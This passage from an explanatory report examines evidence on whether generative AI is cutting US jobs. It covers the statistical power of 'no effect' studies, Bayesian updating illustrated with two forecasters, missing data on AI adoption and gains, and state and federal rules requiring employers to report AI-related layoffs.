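A study can also find no effect because it isn't precise enough. Meng and Chen tested how much job loss the reassuring American studies rule out. American workers surveyed between late 2024 and mid-2026 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by roughly 0.36% for every 1% of working time spent using AI.

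Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by Yale's Budget Lab that had found broad stability. The margin of error allowed for a fall in employment of up to 0.39%. The data are therefore compatible both with AI having eliminated no jobs and with every hour it saved having become an hour of lost employment.

This shows why several findings of "no effect" may together be weaker evidence than they seem. It doesn't make the second possibility likely, and the calculation assumes, without testing it, that the time people spend with AI rises in proportion to their occupation's exposure score. The problem should shrink as people use AI more. In another of Meng and Chen's comparisons, across 686 occupations, the same estimate would have ruled out the possibility that all the saved time turned into job losses if AI had saved twice as much time.

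### How far should evidence move people?

Suppose Ines is 80% sure that AI is the main cause of the fall in young Americans' employment in exposed office jobs, and Paul thinks there is only a 20% chance. A new study finds that junior hiring fell most at firms that use AI. They agree that this result had a 60% chance if AI is the main cause and a 30% chance if it isn't, so it was twice as likely if Ines is right. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, is easiest to use with odds:

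new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the view is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Ines's odds double from 4:1 to 8:1, which raises her probability from 80% to 89%. Paul's odds double from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises his from 20% to 33%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has shrunk only from 60 percentage points to 56.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if AI is the main cause | Ines | Paul | Gap |
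|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 2 | 89% | 33% | 56 points |
| 10 | 98% | 71% | 26 points |
| 100 | 99.8% | 96% | 4 points |

Several independent studies that each provide modest evidence can together be as informative as one strong study. If four independent results were each twice as likely if AI is the main cause than if it isn't, together they would be 16 times as likely, and would raise Paul's estimate of the probability that AI is the main cause from 20% to 80%. Four analyses of the same payroll records would raise it much less, because any flaw in the records would affect them all.

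The arithmetic no longer narrows the gap when people disagree about how likely the evidence was under each explanation. Paul may think that firms which use AI also have more remote staff, and that remote work alone would have produced the same result. He then considers the evidence equally likely whether or not AI was the main cause, so he stays at 20% while Ines rises to 89%, and the gap grows to 69 percentage points. If he thinks the result was twice as likely without AI as the main cause, he falls to 11% and the gap grows to 78 points.

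More data of the same kind would then increase their disagreement. They would do better to test the assumption they disagree about, for example by studying firms that adopted AI but have all their staff on site. They should also write down both probabilities before they see the results.

The same rule shows how much to learn from a finding of no effect. Suppose a study has a 30% chance of detecting AI's effect if Ines is right, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if she is wrong. If the study detects nothing, her confidence should fall only from 80% to about 75%. If the study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the same result should lower her confidence to about 46%.

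### What data are missing?

Shenk argues that the data to test rival forecasts already exist and that governments don't analyse them for this purpose. That is largely true of data on wages by occupation, but much less true of the data that would show who gains from AI.

**Firms' use of AI.** AI use is harder to measure than robot use because, as Lee notes, the same AI model may do quite different work in two firms, or for two people with the same job. Shenk reports that US Census Bureau surveys put AI adoption below 10% in most sectors, but 62% of the large firms that Raymond and Dillon studied had Copilot by mid-2025. Both figures can be right, because a survey that counts firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. A firm that answers "yes" may also have given AI to all its staff or to only one manager.

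Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes a July 2026 Senate hearing at which the researcher Liya Palagashvili proposed two improvements. The government could link firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, and it could add each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file. These are probably the most useful changes available, since they build on data the government already collects.

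The hearing concerned the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and encourage companies to voluntarily share data on their use of AI. Firms with something to hide could decline to share, a common problem with voluntary data.

**Changes in tasks.** The O\*NET database records some changes in what jobs involve. Lund and colleagues count twelve quarterly updates since 2023 in which its editors added, dropped or re-rated tasks. But O\*NET describes each occupation in general, so it can't show what happened to the tasks of one firm's accountants after the firm bought an AI system.

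AI companies' data are more detailed. Researchers have matched conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Bing Copilot to work tasks. But Mouchel and colleagues warn that such data depend on the platform and on who has adopted it. If an AI company wins a large contract with law firms, lawyers may seem to be using more AI when they have only switched products. Conversations also don't show whether the user later got a raise or lost her job.

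Raymond and Dillon's study linked GitHub's customer records to employment data, which shows the kind of evidence companies could add. They point out that other suppliers also sell upgrades through scheduled contract reviews, so researchers could repeat the method for newer AI. Each study would need the supplier's permission, which gives companies some control over which questions researchers can answer.

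**Ownership of the gains.** When an insurer saves money with rented AI, the benefit may go to its shareholders, its customers, the AI supplier or the chipmaker. To trace it, researchers would have to link the insurer's AI spending to its profits and prices, then find out who owns the shares, including those in pension funds. This gap in the evidence gets the least attention. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. They focus mainly on better workforce data and support for training, neither of which would show who receives the profits.

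Exposure scores rely on English descriptions of American jobs, and Lund and colleagues note that the AI models that rate tasks perform less well in some languages. Even in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard could study only occupations with a clear American equivalent. The problem is worse in poorer countries, where many people work informally, without a job title or a payslip. The American proposals won't help with this, but adding a few questions about AI to existing household surveys would be a cheap start.

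### Can employers say which jobs AI took?

American lawmakers have put much of their effort into making employers report AI-related job cuts. The table shows the main rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | What employers report | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether layoffs are related to AI | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether job cuts are connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October 2026 |
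| California Senate Bill 951 | Details of mass layoffs that AI wholly or substantially caused | Signed in September 2026, in force from July 2027 |
| New York Senate Bill 8706 | Yearly estimates of jobs cut, added or left unfilled because of AI | Awaiting the governor's signature in September 2026 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly counts of AI-related layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining | Before Congress |

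The results so far are hard to reconcile. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no New York layoff notice cited AI in the first year of the state's rule. Yet Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, found that employers across the United States had blamed AI for 142,393 cuts by the end of November 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier. The 2026 figure was 21% of all the cuts the firm counted.

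Neither count measures the effect of AI. A company with weak sales may tell investors that it is cutting jobs because of AI, which makes the cuts look planned, and then leave AI off an official form to avoid trouble with unions or regulators. The increase since 2025 could mean that AI is replacing more people, or only that more employers now consider AI an acceptable explanation for job cuts.

The wording of each rule also affects the count. Suppose a bank cuts 100 jobs, mostly because it lost customers but partly because a chatbot now answers simple questions. Under the New York State Senate (2026) bill, the bank would count employees displaced "in full or in part" because of AI, so it might report all 100. California's law applies only when AI wholly or substantially causes the displacement (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026), so the bank might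 report none.

A more serious limitation is that layoff notices cover layoffs, while the best evidence concerns hiring. The firms in Raymond and Dillon's study cut junior hiring sharply without dismissing more people, so even accurate layoff notices would have missed the effect. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the state's bill would also have required employers to report when AI led them to permanently stop hiring for an occupation. The law firm Littler's summary of the signed law, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, mentions only mass layoffs, relocations and terminations.

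The other New York bill and the federal one would both count unfilled posts. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) lists them among the items in the federal reports. But to count them, a manager would have to guess how many people the firm would have hired without AI, a counterfactual that economists also struggle to estimate. A firm that shrinks because a rival uses AI better could also truthfully report that its own use of AI eliminated no jobs.

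Employers' reports can still be useful as leads. If notices from several states began to list insurance claims handlers, researchers could check payroll records to see whether insurers that adopted AI early had cut those jobs first. California's notices may help because, according to the bill digest in GovBuddy's *SB 951*, employers must include the job functions that AI will take over.

An even better approach would be to ask employers for facts they know, such as when they started using AI, for which tasks and with how many staff, and leave the question of cause to researchers. Under the New York bill, the state would collect some of this, including how often and how long firms use AI, but would publish only combined figures by industry, place and size of business. Researchers could learn far more if the state let them link each firm's answers to its payroll records under confidentiality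 rules.
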